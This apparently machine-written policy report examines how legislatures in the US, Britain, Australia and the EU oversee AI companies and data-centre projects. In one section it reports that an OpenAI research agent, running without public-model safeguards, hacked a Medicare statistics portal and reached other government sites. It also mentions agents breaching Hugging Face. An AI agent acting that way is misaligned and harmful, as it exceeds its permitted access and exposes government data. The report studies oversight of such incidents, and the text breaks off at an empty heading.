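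Legislators can stop the tax credit more easily than any of the other requests. The credit would require a change in the law, so the chairs of the tax-writing committees, who will be Democrats from January, could block it by leaving it out of their bills. They would not have to persuade OpenAI or the White House to give anything up.

A promise never to bail out AI companies is harder to enforce. Warren's main fear was that OpenAI would borrow so much, and from so many other companies, that the government would have to rescue it to protect the economy. If lenders expect a rescue, they may already be charging too little interest for the risk, which gives the company part of the benefit of a guarantee without a vote in Congress. Common Dreams' *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself* (2026) reports that House progressives urged Congress in October 2026 to reject bailouts in advance. Such a statement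 can affect what lenders expect, but it cannot bind a later Congress in a financial crisis. Altman has also said that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. Neither position has been tested, because no large AI company has yet asked for a rescue.

### The Energy Department's land in Ohio

The US government decided whether the largest data centre planned in Ohio could go ahead, because it owns the land. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, plans to build the 10-gigawatt data centre through its subsidiary SB Energy, on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant near the town of Piketon.

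Parts of the plan were public before the announcement, but they didn't make the whole plan obvious. In 2025 the Energy Department published a list of 16 federal sites where it might invite technology companies to build, and the Ohio plant was on it, according to the Associated Press report carried by WDBO. The government had also disclosed plans for a $33.3 billion gas power plant in southern Ohio, which Japan would pay for under a trade and investment agreement. Two federal agencies did not say until 20 March 2026 that the gas plant would mostly power a data centre, according to WYSU's *Feds announce huge natural gas plant, data center project in southern Ohio* (2026).

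The groundbreaking ceremony took place the same day. Photographs from the Department of Energy (2026) show the energy and commerce secretaries alongside federal and state elected officials. Some of those officials must have been invited in advance, but it is unclear whether anyone had asked for their views, or whether the department had told the committees that oversee it about the lease.

Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, was the senator best placed to hear of the project early, but he had little reason to object to it. He had promised to bring prosperity to the area and praised the project as "fully funded", contrasting it with Intel's delayed chip factory in the state, which relied on federal subsidies. The first phase is a $10 billion, 800-megawatt data centre that would create 4,000 construction jobs but only 300 to 400 permanent ones, according to WVXU's *Sen. Moreno* (2026). Most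 legislators would welcome such investment in their own state, so serious questions are more likely to come from members from other states, who usually hear about a project later.

On 1 July Warren, Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representative Melanie Stansbury asked SoftBank about a reported gift to President Trump's planned library. SoftBank confirmed that it had given $50 million in January, two months before the government announced the lease. The lawmakers published the reply on 6 August. *SoftBank Confirms $50 Million Donation to Trump Library* (2026), a release from Warren's office, stresses the timing of the gift.

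SoftBank (2026) replied that it had also given to earlier presidents' libraries, and that this gift would help create a space about US-Japan relations. The dates raise a fair question about favouritism, but they do not establish that the gift influenced the lease, especially since the site had been on the government's list since 2025. To find out, investigators would need to know when the lease talks began and whether anyone involved in them mentioned the gift.

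The letter drew out a date that the public had not known, without a subpoena, but it is not known to have changed the lease. Warren told CBS News, in *Trump's $950 million presidential library on collision course with Democratic Congress*, that the library's donors "will have to answer to a new majority". Democrats will have subpoena power in January, but by then the developer will have had more than nine months to build.

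The project's phases could give Congress more time than that suggests, because the first 800 megawatts are only 8 per cent of the planned data centre. The power supply is harder to divide. The gas plant and $4.2 billion of new transmission lines are meant for the whole site, so stopping at the first phase after they are built would leave most of their capacity without its intended customer. SB Energy has promised to offer spare power to the public grid, which would recover some of the cost. Still, a committee that wanted a smaller project would do much better to raise it before the gas plant is built.

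Congress also has less financial control here than it had over the Manhattan Project, whose directors eventually had to ask legislators for money. SB Energy has agreed to pay for the transmission lines, and the money for the gas plant comes from Japan. Congress does fund the cleanup of the old uranium plant and could attach a condition about the land to that funding, but Trump could veto the bill.

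### A campus in Abu Dhabi

An overseas data centre can depend on two governments. In May 2025 the presidents of the United States and the United Arab Emirates unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* describes it as the largest such project outside the United States. A subsidiary of the Emirati AI company G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with the participation of OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia.

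Congress had raised concerns about G42 a year earlier, when Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in it. *Commerce-backed deal with Emirati AI giant sets off alarm bells in Congress* (2024) reported that Microsoft had given the House Foreign Affairs Committee two briefings in a month, while the Biden administration had not given a comprehensive one. A person familiar with the talks complained that Congress wanted to hear from a government employee rather than someone with a financial interest in the deal. Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, two Republican committee chairs, later asked for an intelligence assessment and a White House briefing, according to Digital Watch's *US lawmakers question Microsoft’s $1.5B AI investment*.

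A company briefing is a poor substitute for a government one when the disagreement is about national security. Microsoft could explain the contract better than most officials, but it could hardly be neutral about whether G42's past ties to China made the deal too risky, and it probably did not have the intelligence that McCaul and Moolenaar wanted.

Most of the known objections to the 2025 campus came after the announcement. Chuck Schumer and seven other Democratic senators wrote to the secretaries of state and commerce on 19 May, four days after the Commerce Department announced the project. They asked for safeguards to protect human rights and to keep the technology from reaching Russia or China (The National, 2025). Another group, including Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, issued a joint statement of concern. The agreement between the two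 governments was not a treaty, so the Senate had no vote on it.

The objectors still had some time because the two governments announced the deal before completing it. In a Reuters report carried by The New Arab, four sources said there was no clear timeline for completion. Two expected the United States to ban Chinese technology at the campus and restrict the employment of Chinese nationals there. The sources also mentioned opposition from Republicans and Democrats over the Emirates' ties to China. That opposition may have contributed to the conditions, but officials had security reasons of their own, and nobody has published a request from a legislator that matches a particular condition.

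Construction went ahead, and by October 2025 the first 200 megawatts were on schedule to open in 2026, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). The data centre needs American chips, which the Commerce Department can refuse to license, so the United States can back out later than it can in Ohio. But backing out becomes harder as the campus grows, because refusing chips to a nearly finished data centre would anger a partner that had spent billions relying on an American promise, and might push it towards Chinese suppliers. A chair who wants stricter terms has the best chance of getting them before the host country builds.

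### How Virginia's legislators review incentives in private

Closed consultation is much more regular in some US states than in Congress. Virginia has a permanent body for it, the Major Employment and Investment (MEI) Project Approval Commission. Its voting members are seven legislators from the House of Delegates and five from the Senate, and two cabinet secretaries attend without a vote. The legislature created the commission in 2009 to advise on incentives for companies. It must review any package that is worth more than $10 million or includes an incentive not already in state law.

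The Code of Virginia's *Review of incentive packages* and the commission's published agendas show how a review works:

1. State officials negotiate with the company, usually under a code name. Recent examples include "Genesis" and "Dipper".
2. At least five business days before the commission meets, officials send figures to the staff of the two committees that write the budget. These cover the value of the incentives, the expected return to the state, wages, the company's investment and what it has received before.
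3. The commission closes its meeting to the public, and officials explain the package. At a meeting in December 2023, the secretary of finance did this, according to Virginia's MEI Commission (2023).
4. Members return to open session, certify that they kept to subjects the law lets them discuss in private, and vote. They can take up to seven days after the presentation to decide.
5. An endorsement needs four of the seven delegates and three of the five senators. Three senators can therefore stop a package by withholding their votes.
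6. The state makes its offer. If the package needs new money or a new law, the whole legislature must also approve it.

These legislators are much better equipped than members in a Gang of Eight briefing. They have expert staff who have the figures, they hear of a package before the state has promised it, and the package fails if they do nothing. The commission is formally advisory, but officials who ignored it would later have to ask its members' own committees for the money.

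The commission's largest known data-centre package went to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. In January 2023, before the full legislature had voted on it, Governor Glenn Youngkin announced that the company would invest $35 billion in Virginia by 2040 and create at least 1,000 jobs. The state offered a grant of up to $140 million and up to 15 more years of exemption from sales and use tax on data-centre equipment. The governor's office said officials had worked with the commission to secure the project.

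The full legislature approved the plan within months. By then, voting no would have meant opposing what the governor's office was calling the largest capital investment in Virginia's history. A member who did so would have had some public support, since Fortune (2023) reported growing local concern about data centres and quoted an opponent who said that communities were uniting against them. The private review had made it politically harder for the legislature to reject the plan, though it was still legally free to do so.

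The legislature attached stricter terms to the grant than the announcement had suggested. The Code of Virginia's *Cloud Computing Cluster Infrastructure Grant Fund* requires a company to invest at least $50 billion and create at least 1,500 well-paid jobs. Legislators may have asked for more, or Amazon may have planned more than it first announced. Local governments must also contribute at least twice what the state fund pays, or at least $280 million if Amazon receives the full $140 million.

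The $140 million grant is 0.4 per cent of a $35 billion investment, and it is small beside the tax exemption. JLARC, the legislature's audit agency, found that Virginia's data-centre exemption cost more than $1 billion in the 2024 fiscal year. Earlier estimates had put it at $80 million to $100 million a year. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, lists the value of Amazon's exemption as undisclosed.

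Most data centres can get that exemption without any review, because state law excuses a project from the commission if its only incentives are tax breaks open to every qualified company. Legislators therefore examine a $10 million grant in detail but may never review a far more valuable exemption, which companies are entitled to under a rule legislators approved years ago.

The commission did review a problem with one exemption in 2024. Compass Datacenters had received $22.2 million in tax benefits in return for a promise to invest $150 million and create 50 jobs. It exceeded the investment target but had created only 38 jobs, so the commission gave it until July 2025 to create the other 12. Virginia's MEI Commission (2025) reported that this was the company's second extension. Leniency was reasonable because Compass had kept the more valuable part of its promise, but the case suggests that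 it is hard to take back an incentive from a company that has already built.

### Virginia tries to end its exemption

Louise Lucas, who chaired both the commission and the Senate's finance committee, tried to end the exemption in the 2026 budget. Her plan would have raised about $1.6 billion, according to the Miami Herald. Governor Abigail Spanberger and the House of Delegates refused, although all of them were Democrats. They argued that the state had promised companies the tax break until 2035 and that breaking the promise would damage its reputation with businesses.

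The dispute delayed the budget for four months. Luke Torian, who chaired the House committee that writes the budget, sat on the commission with Lucas. Yet WHRO (2026) reported that the two largely did not meet in the later months. Lucas could hold up the whole budget, a far heavier penalty than a US senator can impose on an AI company.

In June the legislature kept the exemption she had wanted to repeal, but raised new revenue through a charge of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on the electricity data centres use, with a cap on total revenue. A data centre that drew 100 megawatts all year would use 876 million kilowatt-hours and owe about $9.6 million. Bloomberg Tax's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026) calls the charge unprecedented.

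For these companies, the exemption starts on the date of their agreement with the state's economic development agency. Before that date, a legislator could simply vote against the exemption, but anyone who wants to end it afterwards has to argue that the state should break a promise. The electricity charge let both sides avoid this problem because Virginia had never promised not to tax power.

### Agreements that keep officials silent

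Many developers also ask public officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, which forbid them to discuss a project with the public. The AI Now Institute, in *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development*, cites research that found such agreements in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre. In Wisconsin, developers used them for four of seven major projects, and some officials knew of the plans more than a year before the public did, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026).

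In Pine Island, a Minnesota town of nearly 4,000 people, discussions about a 482-acre industrial project that could include a Google data centre began in late 2023. One resident, quoted in the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Nondisclosure agreements could become no-nos for municipalities*, complained that the public heard of the data centre only in September 2025. The city approved it in January 2026, so residents had four months to respond to a plan that officials had discussed for more than two years.

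Developers and states have good reasons for some secrecy. If a company needs twenty adjoining farms and has bought nineteen, the last owner can ask for several times the normal price after learning that the buyer is Google. A state weakens its position if a rival state knows exactly what it has offered, and Virginia's commission routinely records which other states are competing. Some companies would take a project elsewhere, along with its jobs and tax revenue, if early publicity revealed their expansion plans to competitors.

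Secrecy also weakens objections. A county official who worries about water supplies cannot ask residents to a meeting, consult an independent engineer or tell a state senator whose committee might help, while company lawyers and the officials who want the project can still talk to each other. By the time the agreement ends, the developer may own the land and have designs and a power contract, so it has more to lose from changes and will resist them harder. Later scrutiny still has some value, though the following example came too late for towns whose officials had already approved a data centre. In October 2026, *Senate Investigation Challenges Big Tech’s Case for AI Data Centers* (Popli, 2026) reported on a study co-authored by Warren that accused technology companies of misleading the public about the projects' costs and benefits.

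Legislators in more than a dozen states tried to restrict these non-disclosure agreements, but by 21 August 2026 only Delaware's legislature had passed a transparency measure for data centres, according to *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026). The Florida law on utility costs still allows state agencies to sign them. In Minnesota, a bill to ban municipalities from signing them passed one House committee unopposed, but nine Republicans on another committee voted it down after business groups testified, according to *How Policy Around Data Centers and NDAs Are Moving* (Minnesota Women's Press).

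The proposals differ in how they would be enforced. The Utah Legislature's *Data Center Non Disclosure Amendments* (2026) would have voided nondisclosure agreements and required officials to publish them. A North Dakota draft would let an agency revoke the permit of a company that had signed one, according to News From The States. The threat of losing a permit is likely to deter companies more, because a company that loses only its secrecy is no worse off than if it had never asked for secrecy. The AI Now Institute wants Congress to ban developers nationwide from signing these agreements.

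A time limit on secrecy would keep most of its benefits. There is little reason to hide the buyer's name once the company has secured the land, and its power and water needs can usually be published sooner without naming anyone. Virginia already applies a similar rule to its cloud computing grants, requiring the recommended amount to be public by the first day of the legislative session that will vote on it. Minnesota legislators could have required Pine Island to publish the plan a year before approving it, which would still have left the developer about a year to buy land in private.

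## How parliaments outside the United States have fared

In Australia and Britain, the government needs the support of the lower house to hold office, so ministers normally command a majority there. They can usually pass an AI law they want, and legislators rarely pass one that ministers oppose. Most leading AI developers are also American, and even London-based Google DeepMind has an American owner, so local parliaments have little power over the people who decide on a release.

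### An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

Some weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, one of them got into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get unpublished data from a national health institute, it hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said the agent saw no personal health records.

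| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 6 October | OpenAI testifies in Parliament | 109 |
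| 23 November | A minister releases the government's emails and texts | 157 |

OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. It then emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where staff noticed the message a day and a half later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in late September.

A joint committee of both houses of Australia's parliament was already holding an inquiry into AI, so it could question OpenAI within two weeks. Sam Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), and sent Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, who opened with an apology.

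He conceded that OpenAI should have told the affected agencies much sooner. He said that the company had wanted to understand the facts first and that its staff had treated the breach as a technical matter for technical contacts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites.

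Kwon told the committee about several changes, some of which OpenAI had already made:

- OpenAI would notify affected organisations immediately, even with partial information, and keep them updated.
- It was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches.
- It now monitored models in training in real time, with an alarm for unauthorised contact with the internet.
- It was setting up an Australian taskforce on the risks of more capable AI.

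KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* adds that, according to Kwon, the monitoring had let OpenAI alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. The promise to notify immediately is easier to check than the general assurance about safeguards that Senator Blumenthal recalled from Altman, because an agency that finds an intrusion itself can ask when OpenAI first knew. But if only OpenAI can see a breach, notification still depends on its honesty and the quality of its monitoring.

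Kwon also said that OpenAI now used a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power to improve alignment, which means keeping models from acting against their users' intentions. Altman's 2024 commitment of at least 20 per cent covered all safety work, of which alignment is only a part, so Kwon's figure does not show that OpenAI fell short. A committee could check the commitment by asking what share of computing power goes to safety as a whole.

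Kwon testified in public, and Parliament put the hearing online. No published account mentions OpenAI giving the committee evidence in private. The closed exchanges in this case were between OpenAI and officials, whom the company had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. At Senator Fatima Payman's request, the minister responsible released almost 100 pages of emails and texts, in which staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. The release came almost seven weeks after the hearing, too late for the committee to use the documents in questioning Kwon.

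The committee's influence on policy is easier to trace than its influence on OpenAI. On 12 October its Labor chair, Jo Briskey, and Liberal deputy chair, Jonno Duniam, wrote to Albanese. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* reports that they asked for deadlines to report incidents and for independent safety audits, with experts inside the companies' systems. On 10 November the government announced mandatory independent evaluation and incident reporting, with a new regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) notes that the government described these measures as aligned with the committee's advice.

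Ministers had planned a law on frontier models before the letter, so the committee did not cause them to legislate, but it may have influenced what the law will require. The joint letter should also help in the Senate, where Labor will need votes from other parties.

### Google DeepMind's late safety report

In Britain, the best-known objection to a particular release came long after that release. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published details of its safety tests only on 28 April, in a 17-page document that mentioned outside testers without naming them.

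In a letter on 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking promises it made at a 2024 international summit in Seoul, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, and its members emailed their MPs asking them to sign. The signatories, who included the former defence secretary Des Browne, asked the company to clarify its commitments on deployment and government testing. They also wanted a timetable for publishing safety evaluations, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025).

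Google DeepMind told TIME that it had shared the model with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, and with outside experts such as Apollo Research. It said that it was keeping its commitments, but that the institute had received the model only after its release.

The reply answered part of the complaint. Under the Seoul commitments, companies were supposed to explain how, if at all, governments took part in their testing, but they did not have to undergo a government test before release or publish results by a set date. Google DeepMind could therefore say that it had kept to the wording, though a test report published a month after the launch is no use to anyone deciding whether to object to the launch. The legislators complained five months after the launch, when they could only ask for better behaviour next time. They did obtain an answer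 about government testing that the company had previously declined to give the press.

### What select committees obtained in 2026

Select committees, the cross-party groups of MPs that examine government policy, have since obtained much more than the 60 signatories did. At first even the government's own testers were slow to cooperate. In a letter titled *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs that committee, complained to the AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute had then proposed a date when MPs would be away. Byrne copied the letter to the minister for AI.

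Three days earlier Chi Onwurah, another Labour chair, had asked the same minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face breach. Her letter for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), set a deadline of 18 September, and she said she would publish the answer. A minister can reply blandly to such a letter, but it is awkward to ignore a chair from the same party who has announced a deadline.

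On 22 September Byrne's committee sent ten questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta and invited them to a hearing. All four appeared on 13 October, along with four former employees turned whistleblowers and senior officials. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted binding rules and OpenAI wanted some, starting with incident reporting. Google DeepMind would not endorse a mandatory framework when asked directly, and Meta praised Britain's existing regulators.

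On the government's side, De Zoete acknowledged that the AISI does not approve or reject models and cannot stop a company from releasing one, even if it considers the model dangerous. Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, confirmed that the whole regime was voluntary for now.

The committee also obtained conditional promises from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said his company would urgently examine a warning from British intelligence or the AISI, and could halt training or cancel a release. Anthropic's Lord Booth-Smith said his company would withdraw a model if one of these agencies presented convincing evidence of danger. Both added that their companies do not always control models that other companies host.

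These promises give British agencies something like the informal influence over releases that American committee leaders had over arms sales. The influence is weaker because Anthropic would judge for itself whether the evidence was convincing. The AISI can also hardly warn of a fault in a model it has never tested. Parliament's only role in the promise is as a witness to it.

Duff Gordon also gave MPs a reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. He said the model "didn't refuse enough" and "hadn't progressed enough with alignment", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. He had a motive to stress this explanation, because he presented the decision as evidence that OpenAI takes safety seriously, but it agrees with the earlier report about the company's internal tests.

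In November Byrne's committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants a regulator, separate from the AISI, that could delay or prohibit a deployment and pause risky training. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, had made a similar complaint in September. IT Pro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* describes that committee's proposal for a single statutory oversight body.

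On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the other committees, and read out parts of a letter that the AISI had sent him that weekend. The institute believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. The British public heard some of the government's expert advice within days, five months after American officials had told their own testing centre to stop publishing. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI.

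### The White House and Britain's testers

On 16 June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that the AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Three months later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the institute access. The *Financial Times* called this a first for a major model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

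De Zoete acknowledged the gap in a letter to Byrne's committee in September, but stressed that the AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the AISI until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said Washington wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

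Anthropic had said Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. That fits the request, but the company did not say it was acting on one. The American concern also had some merit, because a model that can find severe software flaws may endanger American networks if another government's copy leaks. A short delay would let officials fix the worst flaws first, but a long one would leave British hospitals and banks exposed to a model their own government had not examined.

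Parliament could do little about this directly. It cannot summon an American official, and the companies had far more to fear from Washington, which had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market in June. MPs could question the companies' British representatives and press ministers to raise the matter with the White House. Parliament could also pass a law barring companies from offering a model in Britain until the AISI has tested it.

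Such a law would force a company to choose between American wishes and British customers. If the US government insisted, the company would probably delay the British launch, and British users would lose the model. The threat would still give a company that wants British revenue a reason to argue in Washington for the AISI's access. Onwurah's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had already warned in July, in *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*, that Britain could lose access to foreign AI at its partners' "whim".

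On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Byrne's hearing was two days away, and his written questions to the companies had covered the AISI's access to models. But Burnham had also met Trump in New York in September, and the administration was becoming more open to safety rules at home. Nobody has published evidence that a British legislator or the British government caused the reversal.

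### The European Parliament and the code of practice

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had a law to defend, the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice explains how they can do so. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act.

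Independent experts wrote the code in a process run by the European Commission, the EU's executive, with comments from nearly a thousand participants. MEPs could comment and question the Commission, but they did not draft the code or vote on it, so others had to settle the details that legislators had left open in the Act.

The code's first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The third, in March 2025, moved discrimination, along with several other risks to rights and democracy, onto a list of risks that companies could consider if they chose. Later that month a group of MEPs who had negotiated the Act objected in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Carme Artigas, who had led the negotiations for the member states, also signed. They argued that a code could not make optional what the law required,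 because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

The final code of July 2025 went part of the way towards their position. It names four risks that signatories must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation

Discrimination did not return to the compulsory list, and the optional list disappeared. But signatories must also follow a structured process to identify other systemic risks, and they must consider fundamental rights as part of it.

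The MEPs' letter may have contributed to this change, but civil society groups had made the same complaint, and the drafters had to make the code consistent with the Act regardless. The MEPs' best argument was legal, which helped them because companies would gain little from signing a code that left them unsure whether they were obeying the law.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market (The Next Web, 2026). Parliament cannot do this. It can dismiss the entire Commission by a two-thirds vote, but MEPs are very unlikely to do that over one model, so the threat gives Parliament little influence in an ordinary dispute.

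### Access, leverage and party discipline

American legislators often get better access to the people in charge than foreign parliaments do, but they don't necessarily learn more. Altman met senators in Washington in July but sent others to speak for OpenAI in Sydney and London. The foreign parliaments heard from less powerful witnesses, but in public, where outsiders could check what they said. In early September, by contrast, OpenAI wrote to two House Democrats that it was building automated shutdown capability, but did not give them the logs of the July breach.

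A parliament effectively cannot compel witnesses who are outside the country. Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly refused to appear before a Commons committee investigating Facebook in 2018. That November the committee learned that the founder of Six4Three, an American software company suing Facebook, was visiting London with internal Facebook documents. Parliament's serjeant at arms had him brought to Westminster, where he handed them over under threat of punishment, and the committee published about 250 pages. This method depends on someone with the right documents coming to London. Even within Britain, a Commons committee cannot compel members of the House of Lords, so it could only invite Anthropic's Lord Booth-Smith.

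Companies have more reason to listen to a parliament when they need physical resources in its country. Briskey and Duniam proposed requiring anyone who trains frontier models in Australia to give the country's signals intelligence agency early access to them. A developer that needs Australian land and power might accept this, but one that trains elsewhere could ignore it. The committee's final report suggested relying on the international network of AI safety institutes for models trained abroad, but that network would be vulnerable to the kind of request the White House made in September.

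Party discipline affects committees less than it affects votes. Since 2010 the whole House of Commons has elected most select committee chairs by secret ballot, so party managers do not choose them, and Labour chairs such as Byrne and Onwurah have criticised a Labour government's policy with little obvious penalty. Voting against the government is riskier, especially in Australia. Payman, who obtained the Medicare emails, was a Labor senator until 2024. The party suspended her after she voted with the Greens on recognising a Palestinian state, and she left soon afterwards.

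Legislators in these systems therefore do best when they persuade ministers. Once the prime minister agrees, the chance of a stricter law can go from almost nothing to near certainty, because no president can veto it. That higher chance raises p in the earlier model. Ministers can also talk to companies in ways that legislators cannot. In a call on Saturday 28 November, Burnham pressed Anthropic's Dario Amodei about the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic announced its delay the following Monday. The call may also have influenced that decision, although Amodei had probably settled on the delay before the weekend.

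Byrne's bill has no real prospect of passing unless the government makes time for it. The next King's Speech, which lists the government's bills for the session, will be the first firm sign of whether he has persuaded Burnham.

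## What a legal duty to notify would change

Several American proposals would require AI companies to tell the government about new models or dangerous incidents. In the model described earlier, such a duty raises q, the chance that someone outside the company learns of a plan in time to object. It has much less effect on p, the chance of a penalty for ignoring the objection, and L, the size of that penalty.

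In the earlier numerical example, a decision-maker who would go ahead in secret backs down once a lawmaker objects, so a duty to tell that lawmaker could alone change the decision. But if p is low, a company can obey the notification law and release the model anyway. The main proposals also send most notices to the executive branch, so legislators might still not find out in time.

### Four proposals

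Mark Warner's bill, which Ted Cruz blocked in the Senate on 29 September, would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. According to Roll Call, the board would set enforceable technical standards, and developers would have to give it access to a new model at least 45 days before release. Warner has not given up on the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

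The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, relies more on publication and outside reviewers. The text introduced in July covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Trahan outlined a stronger version on 19 November, but the sponsors had not released its full text by the end of the month.

The AI Kill Switch Act, by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would make companies keep the technical ability to shut down their models and obey emergency orders from the Department of Homeland Security. Anthropic has shown lawmakers its own draft bill, which would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

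| | Warner's bill | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers notice | A planned release; an incident | A deployment; an incident; risks from internal use | An incident | An outside evaluator's finding of imminent risk |
| Who receives it | The AI Safety Board | The public for model reports; Commerce for incidents and internal use | The federal government | Commerce |
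| Timing | 45 days before release; 30 days after an incident, or 72 hours if it threatens national security | By the day of deployment; 72 hours after discovering an incident; every three months for internal use | 15 days after the company learns of the incident | 72 hours after the evaluator finishes |
| If the recipient does nothing | The release can go ahead | The release can go ahead | The model keeps running | The model keeps running |
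| Penalty for silence | No amount reported | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $2 million a day | None reported |

### What triggers notice

A rule that applies only to releases would not cover internal use, where the Hugging Face incident began. The FRONTIER Act's definition of "deploy" excludes internal use, and also excludes giving outsiders a model mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it. The Act would fill part of this gap by requiring large developers to send Commerce a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. But only about ten weeks passed between the first warning signs at OpenAI in early May and the attack in July, so the whole episode could have fallen between two summaries.

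The AI Kill Switch Act has a bigger gap because it would probably not cover unreleased models. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, it covers companies that offer a system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. An unreleased model earns nothing. Anadolu also notes that the emergency powers mostly concern behaviour outside controlled tests, and may not have applied to the breach that prompted the bill.

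Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an earlier trigger in his essay of 30 November. He wants Congress to bar developers, for 60 to 90 days, from using their latest models to train new ones. That wait could start while a model is still in internal use, before the company has promised it to customers. According to The Business Times, he also called for mandatory risk assessments, outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, and government power to halt the development of a model too powerful to contain easily. An embedded evaluator might have noticed the OpenAI agents' message board in May, but could have warned legislators only if the law allowed it.

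### Who hears about it

Congress would learn little from these notices. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the Commerce Department must restrict incident reports to staff with a specific need to know. Congress gets only an annual summary, starting in January 2028, that aggregates the incidents and omits company names. State attorneys general can opt in to receive the reports themselves, so those who do would know more about a particular company's failures than the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee.

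Congress would receive a copy of every emergency order that restricts a model, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). But it would receive no comparable notice when officials learn of a danger and decide not to restrict the model, which may be the decision a legislator most wants to question.

Under this year's voluntary review, the executive branch got access to models without informing legislators, and the five senators who wrote to ask about it called for "a statutory framework", MeriTalk reports. But the bill by Warner, one of the five, would give an executive-branch board access to models, and the board could be just as secretive.

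Congress could fix this by adding one sentence to the bill, requiring the board to notify the chairs and ranking members of named committees on the day it gets access to a model. The notice would give the model's name, its planned release date and whether the developer has found any dangerous abilities. The committees could start asking questions without the weights or the classified test results.

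### How long a company can wait

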